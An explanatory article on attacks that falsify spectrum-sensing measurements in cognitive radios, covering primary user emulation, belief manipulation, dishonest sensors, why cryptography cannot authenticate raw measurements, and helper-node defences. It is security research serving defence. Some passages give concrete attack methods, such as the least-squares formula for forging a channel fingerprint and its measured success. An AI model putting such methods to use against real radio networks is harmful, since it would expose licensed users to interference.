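# Sensory manipulation attacks on machine-learning spectrum sensing

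## How a radio turns received energy into a decision

Spectrum sensing means measuring received radio signals to decide whether a channel is in use and by whom. Radios that share a band use it to find times and frequencies they can transmit on without interfering with others. A sensory manipulation attack is a transmission chosen to make those measurements false. The attacker needs only a transmitter within range and some knowledge of how the radio computes its measurements, without a password or access to the victim's software.

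### Why radios share bands

Two transmitters that use the same frequency at the same time and place interfere with each other, and regulators have few empty bands left to assign. In the United States, nearly all usable spectrum is already allocated, according to *Spectrum Management* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress. A new user must therefore displace an existing one or share with it. In *Data-Driven Spectrum Access Technologies for 6G*, Sohrabi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) consider sharing essential in the 7.125–8.4 GHz band, a leading candidate for sixth-generation (6G) mobile networks, because regulators may be able to relocate only some of the satellite and fixed services there.

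The Radio Regulations of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, rank the services that share a band as primary or secondary. ITU's *Harmful Interference (Terrestrial Services)* (2020) explains that a secondary station must not cause harmful interference to a primary station and cannot claim protection from it, even if the primary station received its frequency later. A secondary station can claim protection only from other secondary stations that receive their frequencies after it does.

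Engineers also call individual radios primary or secondary users. The primary user, or incumbent, is the licensed or protected user of a band. A secondary user may use the band only when it does not disturb the primary user. Secondary users bear almost all the duty to avoid interference, and primary users seldom cooperate with them, as Yi and Liang (2026) point out in *Collaborative Spectrum Sensing in Cognitive and Intelligent Wireless Networks*. A secondary user therefore has to consult a database or listen for primary users itself.

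A sensing decision can affect mobile traffic over a wide area. In one scheme that Sohrabi and colleagues propose, mobile base stations listen for satellite transmissions. Once a network of them confirms a signal, every base station under the satellite's beam stops scheduling traffic on the affected frequencies until sensing shows that the satellite has stopped transmitting. A beam can cover a circle with a radius of tens or hundreds of kilometres.

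### From samples to a statistic

The antenna delivers a small, rapidly varying voltage. The receiver selects the band of interest and converts the voltage into a stream of complex numbers, called I/Q samples, each of which records the amplitude and phase of the signal at one instant. For a receiver with one antenna, the model that Yi and Liang use reduces to two hypotheses about the samples y(n):

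- H₀, channel idle: y(n) = u(n)
- H₁, channel busy: y(n) = h·s(n) + u(n)

Here u(n) is noise, s(n) is the primary user's signal, and h is the channel gain, which describes how the path from transmitter to receiver changes the signal's strength and phase. An attacker's transmission adds another term to either line. The receiver gets only the sum, with nothing in it to show which transmitter contributed which part.

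The radio computes a statistic from N such samples. This is a single number, such as average power or a classifier's score, which the radio compares with a threshold or with competing scores. Sensors differ mainly in the statistic they compute and in what their designers must know beforehand.

The simplest sensor is the energy detector. *Sliding Window Spectrum Sensing for Full-Duplex Cognitive Radios with Low Access-Latency* (2016) gives the usual form of its statistic, the mean squared magnitude of the samples:

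M = (1/N) · Σ |y(n)|², summed over n = 1 to N

If M exceeds a threshold λ, the detector reports "busy"; otherwise it reports "idle". A false alarm is a "busy" report on an idle channel, with probability P_f = Pr(M > λ | H₀). A missed detection is an "idle" report on an occupied channel, with probability P_m = Pr(M < λ | H₁). *Wideband Spectrum Sensing in Cognitive Radio Networks* (2008) notes that false alarms leave free spectrum unused, while missed detections expose the primary user to interference. *Securing Physical-Layer Communications for Cognitive Radio Networks* (Zou, Zhu and colleagues, 2015) reports that IEEE 802.22, a standard for wireless broadband in vacant television channels, requires a detection probability above 0.9 and a false-alarm probability below 0.1.

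In a hypothetical case, the noise has a power of 1, the threshold λ is 1.2, and the detector averages 100 samples. The average of pure noise exceeds the threshold about 3 times in 100, causing a false alarm. A primary signal with half the power of the noise raises the expected average to 1.5, and the detector misses it about 2 times in 100. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but increase misses. Averaging 1,000 samples instead makes both errors very rare.

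All of this depends on knowing the noise power. Suppose it is really 1.25, because of a calibration error or a distant cell that has just started transmitting. The average then settles above 1.2 with nobody on the channel, and taking more samples makes a false detection more certain. Sohrabi and colleagues quantify the problem using the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the signal's power divided by the noise power. If the noise power is known exactly, each tenfold increase in observation time lets the detector find signals 5 decibels (dB) weaker, without limit. (Decibels are logarithmic, and 10 dB is a factor of ten.) But if engineers know the noise power only to within a factor α in either direction, the detector cannot reliably find a signal whose SNR is below α² − 1, however long it listens. That limit is about −2.3 dB for an uncertainty of 1 dB either way, and about −13 dB for an uncertainty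 of 0.1 dB.

### Sensors that look for a particular signal

A waveform detector, or matched filter, multiplies the received samples one by one with a stored copy of the expected signal and adds up the products. A match gives a large total, while unrelated noise mostly cancels out. Observing for ten times as long lowers the SNR the detector needs by 10 dB. Uncertainty about the noise raises the required SNR but doesn't create a floor below which longer observation stops helping. However, the detector must know the incumbent's signal exactly. Sohrabi and colleagues call that assumption unrealistic for satellites and use the matched filter only as an upper bound on what more sophisticated detectors could achieve. A feature detector needs to know less because it looks for some distinctive trait of the signal.

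Yi and Liang also describe detectors that don't need to know the noise power or the waveform. One compares the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly the signals at several antennas vary together. A transmitter makes these signals vary together, unlike independent noise. These methods work well when the noise is uncertain, but generally do worse than the other detectors when it is well known.

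A learned classifier replaces the hand-designed statistic with one that a program derives from examples. Shatov, Schieler and colleagues (2025) observed in *Integrated Radio Sensing Capabilities for 6G Networks* that such methods had become mainstream in research on the physical layer, the part of a network that handles radio signals, but that practical use lagged behind. They considered data the main bottleneck, since good raw radio recordings are harder to collect and label than images or audio.

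*LibIQ* (Olimpieri, Giustini and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library for 5G base stations that classifies signals from blocks of 1,536 I/Q samples in the frequency domain. An energy peak detector finds the strongest part of each block and keeps 600 samples around it. A neural network then takes the real part, imaginary part, magnitude and phase of each sample and returns one of six labels: LTE (a 4G mobile signal), radar, jammer, square wave, triangular wave or no interference. In tests with a network emulator and real transmissions, the network averaged about 97.8% accuracy and took less than 10 milliseconds per prediction. Its main error was labelling about a fifth of the square waves as triangular.

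The "radar" in this experiment was a plain sine wave from a signal generator, so the network learned to label that waveform as radar. The tests also included no attacker, and accuracy on ordinary signals is weak evidence of accuracy on signals designed to fool the classifier. The same caution applies to the comparison that *Self-Adaptive and Robust Federated Spectrum Sensing without Benign Majority for Cellular Networks* (2025) cites, in which energy detection reached roughly 60% accuracy and learned methods came close to perfect. An energy detector's accuracy also depends heavily on the threshold the experimenters chose.

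Other sensors measure how well the radio's own link is working. A receiver can estimate its SNR, its bit error rate (the share of bits that arrive wrong) and its frame error rate (the share of frames, or blocks of data, that fail). It makes these estimates using known symbols in the transmission and checksums on the data. The radio uses these estimates to choose its power, coding and modulation (how it maps bits onto the radio wave). A faster modulation packs more bits into each symbol but needs a cleaner channel.

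### Radios that reason and radios that learn

A cognitive radio adjusts its own settings to suit the conditions it measures. *Security in Cognitive Radio Networks* (Clancy and Goergen, 2008) bases its account of sensor attacks on a simple model of such a radio. At the bottom is a software-defined radio, in which a program can change the frequency, power and modulation. The radio's current settings and sensor outputs go into a knowledge base, a set of logical expressions that describes the radio's state. Software can rewrite the settings but can only read the sensor values.

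A reasoning engine works on this knowledge base. It holds a list of possible actions, each with its effect and the conditions under which it applies, and searches for the combination that scores best on an objective such as data rate. A policy radio has only this engine. A learning radio adds a learning engine, which tries out settings, stores how well they performed and uses that record in later decisions. A classifier like LibIQ's works as a sensor, and because its network stays fixed after training, it does not make a radio a learning radio in this sense.

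Sensory manipulation is one of three classes of attack that Clancy and Goergen distinguish. The attacker sends radio signals chosen to put false values into the radio's knowledge base. The reasoning engine may then work correctly and still pick a bad setting. Clancy and Goergen argue that cryptography cannot secure the sensors' output because the sensors operate on raw radio energy. The damage to a policy radio is temporary because its next measurements are sound once the false signal stops.

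A belief manipulation attack uses false sensor values to teach a learning radio something false that outlasts the attack. Suppose an attacker interferes whenever the victim switches to a faster modulation. A policy radio runs slowly only while the interference continues, but a learning radio may come to associate fast modulation with poor data rates and keep avoiding it after the attacker has left.

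In one of the paper's examples, a radio learns to jam the primary user. Its objective is f = w₁T − w₂I, where T is its throughput, I is the interference it causes to the primary user, and the weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each counts. The attacker blocks the channel whenever the primary user is idle, using a waveform that the radio's sensors do not detect. The radio can then communicate successfully only while the primary user is transmitting, so it learns to transmit at exactly those times. This happens only if w₁T exceeds w₂I, a condition the paper does not state. Otherwise the radio does better by staying silent, so a designer can remove the incentive by setting w₂ high enough.

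These attacks work only on radios that learn while they operate. Clancy and Goergen consider radios immune to them if they observe their surroundings once and then search offline for the best settings, because the attacker cannot match the interference to the setting the radio is trying.

Their third class is self-propagating behaviour, in which one radio enters a state where its transmissions push a neighbour into the same state, and the effect spreads from radio to radio through an area. The authors call this a cognitive radio virus, and it could in principle pass between radios that never exchange a packet. They argue that radios sharing a resource already tend to settle into common behaviour, so an attacker might steer them towards a harmful one, but they do not construct such a state. They argue from scenarios throughout the paper, without simulations or radio tests, so they identify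 weaknesses in the design but do not measure how hard these would be to exploit in practice.

### What the attacker wants the radio to measure

An attacker who wants an idle channel to look busy usually uses primary user emulation, which means imitating a primary user's signal so that secondary users leave the channel. Chen, Park and Reed named the attack in *Defense against Primary User Emulation Attacks in Cognitive Radio Networks* (2008). Any signal with enough power will fool an energy detector, but fooling a waveform detector or a classifier requires a closer imitation. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) separates selfish emulators, who want the vacated channel for themselves, from malicious ones, who want to stop others from sharing it.

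Making a busy channel look idle causes a different harm, because the secondary user then transmits over the primary user. This is harder to do against an energy detector, since adding an unrelated signal raises the average power. The attacker needs another method, perhaps inflating the noise estimate that the radio uses to set its threshold, or disturbing the primary signal enough that a classifier misclassifies it.

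The remaining aim is to distort the radio's estimate of link quality. Short bursts of interference can make a good link look poor, so the radio lowers its data rate or moves elsewhere. If the estimate is too high, the radio chooses a data rate that the link can't support, and its frames fail.

### Jammers and dishonest sensors

A plain jammer sends enough interference to stop the intended receiver from recovering the data, and the interference need not resemble any particular signal. Zou and colleagues place jamming in the "action" stage of a cognitive radio's cycle, when the radio is already communicating, and primary user emulation in the earlier "observation" stage. An emulator can succeed without corrupting any data, because the secondary users leave the channel voluntarily.

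The literature does not consistently distinguish sensory manipulation from jamming. *Jamming Attacks and Anti-Jamming Strategies in Wireless Networks* (2021) treats emulation as a kind of jamming specific to cognitive radio, and the attacker who punishes fast modulation sends an ordinary jamming signal. That attack is still sensory manipulation because the attacker cares less about the lost frames than about the error rate the radio records in its knowledge base as a result.

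In collaborative sensing, each radio sends its measurement or its decision to a fusion centre, which combines them by a rule such as a majority vote. A dishonest participant can measure the channel correctly and report something else. Chen, Park and colleagues (2008), in *Toward Secure Distributed Spectrum Sensing in Cognitive Radio Networks*, treat this as a separate threat from emulation and call it spectrum sensing data falsification. It is also called a Byzantine attack. The motives are much the same as an emulator's. *Byzantine Attack and Defense in Cognitive Radio Networks* (2015) describes both selfish sensors and vandals who want to interfere with the primary user.

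Sensory manipulation makes an honest radio report a false measurement, whereas a dishonest sensor falsifies the report of a sound one. If a network combines its sensors' reports carelessly, one deceived radio may be enough to mislead it. Clancy and Goergen give the example of an 802.22 network configured so cautiously that every device changes frequency when a single one detects a television signal, so an attacker who fools one device moves them all. Zou and colleagues note that majority voting helps against dishonest sensors as long as they are few. It helps much less against a fake television signal strong enough to reach most of the honest sensors, because they will then vote that a television signal is present.

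## Why cryptography protects the report and not the measurement

Authentication works on messages, and a radio has no message to authenticate until it finishes measuring. An attacker who falsifies the measurement therefore acts before any key is used. Later work on many kinds of sensor supports this argument, but the argument covers less than its best-known wording suggests.

### What a message authentication code guarantees

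A message authentication code is a short tag, computed with a secret key, that shows a message came from a key holder and arrived unaltered. The sender runs the message m and the key k through a public algorithm and attaches the result, t = MAC(k, m). The receiver, who holds the same key, repeats the calculation on the received message and accepts it only if the two tags match. If an attacker changes one digit of m, the old tag no longer matches, and without k the attacker can do little better than guess the new one. *Message Authentication Codes MAC*, a page by the US standards institute NIST, describes the purpose as assuring message integrity and source authenticity, and states that the sender and receiver must first establish the secret key.

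The calculation does not depend on whether m is true. Suppose a sensor monitors a television channel that nobody is using. Its own noise is −100 dBm (decibels relative to one milliwatt), and it reports "busy" whenever the total power exceeds −95 dBm. An attacker then transmits a signal that reaches the sensor at −85 dBm, bringing the total power to −84.9 dBm. The sensor has not been compromised and is working correctly, so it sends the fusion centre the message "channel busy, −85 dBm, 12:00" with a valid tag. The fusion centre verifies the tag and counts the channel as occupied.

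The tag prevents an outsider from changing "busy" to "idle" on the way, inventing a report in this sensor's name, or, if the fusion centre checks the time, resending yesterday's report as today's. Yet the report still misleads the network. The figure of −85 dBm is an accurate measurement of the power at the antenna, but the word "busy" is false, because the rest of the network will take it to mean that a television station is on the air. The sensor's designers assumed that only a primary user produces that much power, and cryptography cannot check that assumption. A digital signature, which the sender makes with a private key and anyone can check with a public one, would also be valid on this report. Similarly, if counterfeit GPS signals shifted the position that a Wi-Fi access point computes, a spectrum database would also accept the encrypted message reporting that position.

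Trusted sensors move the key closer to the hardware. *I Am a Sensor and I Approve This Message* proposed them for mobile devices in 2010 because phone users could easily fabricate readings and sometimes had a motive to. A trusted spectrum sensor would make it much harder for a participant to measure one thing and report another. It would not protect against a transmitter across the street, because the transmitter's energy is already in the reading when the sensor signs it.

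### The statistic comes before the key

With the attacker included, the received samples are

y(n) = h_p·s(n) + h_a·a(n) + u(n)

where s(n) and u(n) are the primary user's signal and the noise, as before, a(n) is the attacker's signal, and h_p and h_a are the channel gains of the two paths. The receiver's filters shape the noise too. A report then comes about in five steps:

1. The two signals add up in the antenna, and the receiver's circuits add noise.
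2. The receiver converts the sum into the samples y(n).
3. Software computes a statistic T(y) from the samples.
4. The software turns T(y) into a decision.
5. It writes the decision into a message m and attaches MAC(k, m).

The key is first used in step 5, so the attacker can influence all four earlier steps without knowing the key.

For an energy detector the consequence is simple arithmetic. If the signals and the noise are unrelated, the products between them average out, and the expected average power is

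E[M] = |h_p|²·P_s + |h_a|²·P_a + σ²

with P_s and P_a the transmitted powers and σ² the noise power. The detector sees one number and cannot recover three from it. In the earlier example, a primary signal with half the power of the noise raised the average to 1.5. An attacker's signal that arrives with the same power has the same effect.

A statistic that depends on finer detail in the signal is harder to fool, but an attacker who reproduces that detail can still fool it. Suppose the primary user is silent and the attacker transmits so that h_a·a(n) equals the h_p·s(n) that a real primary user would have produced. The samples are then identical to those from a real primary user except for the noise, which is random in either case. Any function of the samples therefore behaves the same way, whether it is a matched filter, an eigenvalue test or a neural network.

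*Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes* (Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues, 2026) studies Wi-Fi devices that infer movement or breathing from the way bodies disturb their signals. It describes any sensor as a chain from an event to a signal, a measurement, a set of features and finally an inference. It argues that if an attacker reproduces the measurement a real event would have caused, no later step that uses only that measurement can detect the fraud, even if the classifier is perfect. An adversarial perturbation, by contrast, works only because the classifier has a weakness.

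A laboratory experiment tested how closely an attacker could imitate genuine recordings using a metasurface, a panel of small, electronically switched reflectors that changes how signals reflect around a room. A classifier that recognised five activities was right about 92% of the time on genuine recordings. It gave the fakes the attacker's intended label 58% of the time when the panel was calibrated with an eavesdropping antenna, and 34% when it was calibrated on a replica of the victim's set-up, compared with 20% by chance. The attacker also had to place the panel near the victim's devices, and the surroundings had to stay the same. An undetectable fake remains possible in principle, but these fakes often failed.

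Cryptography could still help indirectly in these experiments. In one version of the attack, the attacker learned how the panel affected the victim's measurements by listening to channel reports that Wi-Fi devices send unencrypted. Kortz and colleagues note that encrypting the reports would block that route. The attacker would then know less about how to falsify the measurement, although encryption would not make the measurement itself more authentic.

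The argument assumes that the attacker's copy is perfect and that the receiver has no information besides y(n). Defenders can try to make either assumption false. A receiver with several antennas has a separate gain for each. A transmitter in another place usually produces a different pattern of gains from the primary user's, and no choice of a(n) corrects all of them at once. The receiver can use this difference only if it has some record of the pattern to expect.

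Radio attackers are also weaker in one respect than the attacker cryptographers usually assume, who can stop or rewrite any message. Armknecht and Müller (2024), in *Towards a Cryptographic Model for Wireless Communication*, object that this assumption ignores physics. A radio attacker can only send more signals, which collide with the legitimate ones, and the result depends on everyone's position. A defender can therefore often catch a poor imitation. But the strength of a message authentication code, unlike that of any test on y(n) alone, doesn't depend on the attacker's antenna or position.

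### Three versions of the claim

Clancy and Goergen wrote in 2008 of sensor statistics that "there is no cryptographic means of securing them". They apply the claim to every sensor on their list, from energy detectors to frame error rates, but offer no formal proof. Elsewhere in the paper they extend it to all the attacks they describe, and recommend programming radios with some "common sense" instead. They contrast sensor statistics with data at higher layers of the network, which encryption, integrity checks and mutual authentication can protect even from an attacker who sees all the traffic, although such an attacker can still block it. A cognitive radio that uses protected data can learn more reliably which neighbour is transmitting and when.

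*Physical-Layer Integrity for Wireless Messages* (Tippenhauer, Rasmussen and Capkun, 2016) describes attacks on genuine messages from genuine senders. The attacker changes a property of the signal, such as its time of arrival, strength or angle of arrival, without changing the data it carries. A message authentication code therefore still verifies, but a receiver that uses the changed property as a measurement gets a wrong answer. Tippenhauer and colleagues call the absence of such changes physical-layer message integrity.

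The paper's main example is delay. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so if a receiver judges distance by one-way travel time, a message that arrives a microsecond late makes its sender seem 300 metres further away. Delays can also upset clock synchronisation and the phase measurements that power grids rely on. A valid key does not protect a signal's physical properties by default. Protecting some of them deliberately may still be possible, and the paper proposes a protocol that uses special encoding and modulation to detect changes in arrival time.

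*Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, 2019) gives the most general version of this argument, calling the conversion of a physical quantity into an analogue property "a process that fundamentally cannot be authenticated". A thermometer turns heat into a voltage, but nothing in the voltage shows what caused it. Cryptography can mostly secure communication between digital devices, but it can protect a measurement only after it has been digitized. Building the sensor, converter and processor into one chip with a protected digital output does not remove the weakness. Researchers have fooled gyroscopes and accelerometers of this type with sound at their resonant frequencies.

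Ordinary spectrum spoofing, however, falls outside that survey. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen define an out-of-band attack as one that enters through an interface not meant for communication and makes the digitised value differ from the true physical property. Ultrasound that a microphone records as speech meets this definition, but a flame held to a thermometer does not, because the thermometer really is hot. A fake television signal is also excluded, because it enters through the antenna at the frequency the sensor is supposed to measure and its power is really there. If anything, their conclusion applies more strongly to spoofing. Out-of-band attacks exploit hardware imperfections that a better design might reduce, but even a perfect power meter would include the spoofer's power in its reading.

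### The general theory of sensor attacks

Researchers have since tried to develop a theory that covers the scattered attacks on microphones, cameras, touchscreens and medical devices. Three of the resulting surveys have titles beginning with "SoK", short for "systematization of knowledge".

In 2020 Yan, Shin and colleagues, in *SoK*, modelled a sensor as a series of components, each of which turns an input and some noise into an output:

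x_{i+1} = f_i(x_i, n_i)

An attacker adds a signal of their choosing at one or more of these stages. Most sensor components treat whatever reaches them as valid, which the survey calls a "chain of blind trust". A successful attack usually takes several steps, such as getting a signal into a wire and then shifting it to a frequency the sensor will keep. A designer can defeat the attack by blocking any one step.

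*SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by how the unwanted signal gets in. Out-of-range attacks use the kind of energy the sensor expects, but at a strength or frequency it should not respond to. Cross-field attacks use another kind of energy, such as a laser beam that moves a microphone's diaphragm. One out-of-range mechanism is aliasing. For example, a converter that takes 20 million samples a second cannot distinguish a tone at 23 MHz from one at 3 MHz. Designers put a filter in front of the converter to remove the higher tone, but real filters let some of a strong signal through. A spectrum sensor with a poor filter could therefore detect activity at a frequency where there is none.

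Xiao and colleagues conclude that sensor design alone cannot remove these weaknesses. They also find that feedback control, machine perception, and combining several sensors each help in some cases, but none gives complete protection.

The most recent of the three, Jiang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, draws on more than 80 publications about electromagnetic interference. The voltage at the converter is

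V(t) = V_true(t) + T(V_adv(t))

where T describes how distance, angle, casing and circuitry alter the attacker's signal on its way in. This has the same form as the sum for y(n). Jiang and colleagues observe that analogue-to-digital converters "currently have no security primitives for authentication". "Currently" is a more cautious word than Giechaskiel and Rasmussen's "fundamentally". Still, a future converter could prove only that it had digitised a certain voltage, since the voltage itself arrives without any proof of origin.

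Attacks on spectrum sensing can work from farther away than the attacks in these surveys. Most of the electromagnetic attacks that Jiang and colleagues reviewed need access to the target or a position close to it, and only some work from more than six metres away, because the attacker has to force a signal into wiring not designed to receive it. A spectrum sensor has an antenna and an amplifier built to pick up weak signals from far away.

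Yan and colleagues exclude attacks that change the measured quantity itself, and Xiao and colleagues exclude those that use a sensor's intended input. These exclusions matter for spectrum sensing, as the definition of integrity that Xiao and colleagues adopt helps to show. It requires a measurement to correctly reflect the physical quantity the sensor is designed to measure. By that test, the sensor that reported −85 dBm kept its integrity as a power meter but not as a detector of television stations. Most attacks on spectrum sensing exploit the inference from a signal's power or shape to who is transmitting. Filters and shielding cannot block these attacks without also blocking the signals the sensor is meant to detect.

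Research on radio sensing covers a wider range of defences. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts countermeasures into physical, signal and model layers. These include waveform design, more secure classifier training and checks against other types of sensor.

### Where the claim holds and where it is too broad

A radio that measures the noise level to set its threshold has nobody to share a key with, because noise has no sender. An attacker who raises the noise level therefore leaves no invalid authentication tag to detect. The receiver can disconnect its antenna and measure the noise of its own circuits, but this relies on isolation rather than cryptography, and it misses external noise.

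An idle channel also has no transmitter to authenticate it. A cooperative primary user could broadcast an authenticated statement that the channel is free, but other radios would then be reading a message instead of sensing an idle channel. Physics provides some protection that cryptographic keys cannot, because an attacker can easily add energy to a channel but would struggle to cancel a signal whose exact shape they cannot predict. A low power reading is therefore better evidence that the channel is free than a high reading is that the primary user is transmitting, provided the radio's threshold is sound.

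*Integrity Codes* describes how to use such physical properties to protect a message between devices that share no key. In a simple version, the sender represents each bit by two time slots, one filled with an unpredictable signal and the other silent. An attacker can fill the silent slot but cannot easily empty the full one, so energy in both reveals tampering. The idea remains in use, and Link, Putz and Hollick (2026) consider such codes well suited to pairing devices securely, although low data rates and a sensitive channel limit acoustic versions. But the sender has to cooperate, so the method does not help a radio that listens for an unmodified incumbent.

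Old transmitters, such as those in television stations, radars and satellites, hold no cryptographic key. Their signal formats are often public, and an attacker can copy any feature that a sensor might look for. A television standard could in principle include an authentication tag, but operators would have to change their transmitters, which may not be possible on a satellite already in orbit. They also have little reason to pay for the change, since secondary users bear almost all the duty to avoid interference.

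A cooperating transmitter could add authentication to the signal itself. *Intelligent Forensics in Next-Generation Mobile Networks* (2026) describes schemes in which the transmitter superimposes a tag on its waveform and the receiver checks the tag with a shared secret and a statistical test. If a primary user transmitted such a tag, a secondary user could distinguish it from an imitator. The receiver must also check that the signal is fresh, because an attacker might record the tagged signal and play it back.

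Arrival time is the clearest exception to the claim that cryptography cannot protect a measurement. *Message Time of Arrival Codes* (Leu, Singh and colleagues, 2019) defines a keyed code that protects a message's arrival time in the way a message authentication code protects its content. The protection is strongest against an attacker who wants a signal to seem to arrive early. Since nothing travels faster than light, the attacker has to guess the signal's shape before receiving it, and the key makes that shape hard to guess. Signal strength and phase have no such physical limit, and Leu and colleagues point out that an attacker who relays a signal can set both to match a false distance. A key in the waveform can therefore show who produced a signal, but not how strong it would have been without the attacker. Networks that use their own transmissions for sensing could apply such methods more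 easily than sensors that detect television signals, but *Cross-layer Integrated Sensing and Communication* (2025) still lists the encryption and integrity protection of sensing signals for further study.

Cryptography protects a frame error rate in only one direction. If a receiver counts only the frames whose tags verify, an attacker without the key cannot forge frames to make the error rate look lower than it is. The attacker can still raise the error rate, because interference makes genuine frames fail and no key prevents that. An SNR estimate based on publicly known symbols has no cryptographic protection in either direction.

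Clancy and Goergen's claim therefore holds strictly for average power, noise power and received signal strength, even if every legitimate transmitter has a key. It also holds for the output of a matched filter, feature detector or classifier if the target signal contains nothing secret, as is normal for today's incumbents. It does not hold for the identity of a transmitter that uses a key, the earliest time its signal can arrive, or a count of authenticated frames.

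## Signals that carry a key

Tags made with a secret key would let a secondary user tell a television station from an emulator. Researchers have tried putting the key in a separate device beside the transmitter and putting a tag in the primary signal.

Regulation was the first obstacle to adding a key to primary users' signals. Xie and Wang (2014), in *Detecting Primary User Emulation Attacks in Cognitive Radio Networks*, quote the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) as stating that "no modification to the incumbent system" should be required, and conclude that ordinary cryptographic signatures cannot be applied directly. The quoted words would still allow an operator to add a tag voluntarily, but no scheme could count on that. Some researchers read the words more broadly, as a ban on any change to primary users.

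### A helper beside the transmitter

In 2010 Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Huaiyu Dai proposed a way around the rule. They left the primary transmitter unchanged and put the key in a helper node, a small transmitter fixed close to it, perhaps on the same mast. Liu's 2012 dissertation, *Wireless Physical Layer Security*, gives the full design.

The scheme relies on a fingerprint of the radio channel. A signal reaches a receiver along a direct path and by reflection from the ground and buildings, and each copy arrives with its own strength a, phase φ and delay τ. Together they form the channel impulse response:

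h(τ) = Σ a_l · e^(jφ_l) · δ(τ − τ_l), summed over the paths l = 1 to L

where δ is an idealised instantaneous pulse. A transmitter in another place has different paths and so usually a different fingerprint. The literature calls this a "link signature", although it involves no cryptography.

The secondary user learns and applies the fingerprint in three steps:

1. While the primary user is silent, the helper broadcasts packets that carry a cryptographic signature.
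2. The secondary user verifies the signature and stores the fingerprint of the signal that carried it.
3. When a television signal appears, the secondary user compares its fingerprint with the stored ones. The station and the helper are almost in the same place, so a genuine signal should match.

The helper must itself recognise the primary user, or an emulator could silence it by pretending to be the station. To do this, the helper compares the strength of the first copy of the signal to arrive with that of the second. The direct path from a transmitter a metre or two away is far shorter than any reflected path, so the first copy is much stronger. In one set of indoor recordings, the ratio was about 14 at a distance of 1.45 metres and about 2 at 13.77 metres. The transmitter's power cancels out of the ratio, so transmitting at higher power doesn't help an attacker. Liu calculated that both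 kinds of error would stay below 5% if guards and fences kept attackers at least 90 metres away.

Liu tested the scheme on more than 9,300 fingerprints that other researchers had recorded between 44 radios in an office. With the threshold set to reject 5% of genuine signals, the helper accepted at most 6.6% of signals from radios more than twice as far away as the primary user. Secondary users did worse, accepting up to 32% of impostors at the same setting. Liu attributes this partly to the recordings, in which the nearest radio that could act as the helper was often too far from the one acting as the primary user. Adding one fingerprint from the primary user itself cut the figure to 2.4%, but the secondary user would then need to know that this fingerprint was genuine, which is the problem the helper was supposed to solve.

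The cryptography takes little computing time. The helper picks a random number r_n, hashes it repeatedly so that r_(i−1) = H(r_i), and signs only the final result, r_0. Packet i carries r_i, and a receiver hashes it i times to check that the result is r_0. Nobody else can work out the next value, because the hash function H is easy to compute but hard to reverse. In a prototype built from two software radios, signing a packet took 0.04 milliseconds on average and verifying it took 0.13. The two Fourier transforms that extract the fingerprint took 0.85 milliseconds together. The parts worked together in the prototype, but its bandwidth was too low to test the fingerprints well.

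An attacker could still record a signed packet and resend it from another place, causing the secondary user to store the attacker's fingerprint as the helper's. Sequence numbers do not help a receiver that missed the original packet. Liu addresses this by assigning each hash value to a scheduled time, so receivers with synchronised clocks can reject a late packet.

### Helpers for mobile receivers

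A secondary user that moves has to learn a new fingerprint at each location. The helper's signed packets must also reach about as far as the television signal, which a station may send with thousands of watts. Chandrashekar and Lazos, in *A Primary User Authentication System for Mobile Cognitive Radio Networks*, avoid both problems by placing low-power helpers among the secondary users. Neither the helpers nor the stations move, so each helper learns the stations' fingerprints only once, during installation. The paper assumes that no attackers are present during that period. Helpers can learn the fingerprints because digital television signals regularly repeat known sequences, one of 511 bits and three of 63.

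Each helper then broadcasts a signed message with its location, a sequence number and a list of occupied channels. In a ten-channel system, the list 1001010000 means that channels 1, 4 and 6 are in use. A secondary user treats a channel as occupied if any valid message lists it. This rule helps protect the primary user from interference, but an emulator who deceives one helper can close a channel to every secondary user in that helper's range.

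An attacker could also carry genuine messages from a distant area over a fast link and rebroadcast them. To detect this, the secondary user compares the helpers' stated locations. If a helper's signal travels at most a distance r, a secondary user that hears two helpers more than 2r apart must be receiving a rebroadcast from at least one of them. To decide which group of helpers is local, it checks each group's list against its own sensing and rejects a group that lists too many seemingly idle channels as occupied. This check fails if the attacker also emulates stations on those channels, and the secondary user then has to find the nearest helper by timing signals. Chandrashekar and Lazos support the design with a security analysis and report no measured error rates.

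This variant secures the messages to the secondary user, but the helpers still have to trust a channel fingerprint.

### Forging a channel fingerprint

Both helper schemes assume that an attacker must be very close to the genuine transmitter to reproduce its fingerprint. Chandrashekar and Lazos put the necessary distance at less than three metres. *Mimicry Attacks against Wireless Link Signature and Defense using Time-Synched Link Signature* (Liu and Ning, 2011) showed that this assumption was wrong.

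A receiver measures a fingerprint using a training sequence x that it knows in advance. It receives

y = h ∗ x + n

where ∗ denotes convolution, the adding up of delayed and weighted copies, and n is noise. From y and x the receiver estimates h. An attacker with a different channel h_a can choose a transmission x_a so that h_a ∗ x_a comes as close as possible to the y that the genuine transmitter would have produced. The standard least-squares solution is

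x_a = (H_a* · H_a)⁻¹ · H_a* · y

where H_a is the matrix form of the attacker's channel and H_a* its conjugate transpose. The attacker thus distorts the signal in advance, and the path to the receiver turns it into the expected one. The receiver still assumes that the sender used x, so it calculates the genuine fingerprint.

To do this, the attacker must know roughly what arrives at the receiver, and can find out by placing a sensor nearby. In an experiment at 2.4 GHz, a sensor 2.6 metres from the receiver recorded much the same symbols as the receiver, while one 6.5 metres away did not. At longer wavelengths, such as those used for television, the sensor could be farther away.

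Liu and Ning tested the attack with three software radios. Without mimicry, the receiver detected 91% of the attacker's signals and wrongly rejected 9% of genuine ones. With mimicry, it detected 59% and wrongly rejected 40%, only slightly better than guessing. The receiver supplied the attacker's channel measurements, so these results apply to a very well-informed attacker.

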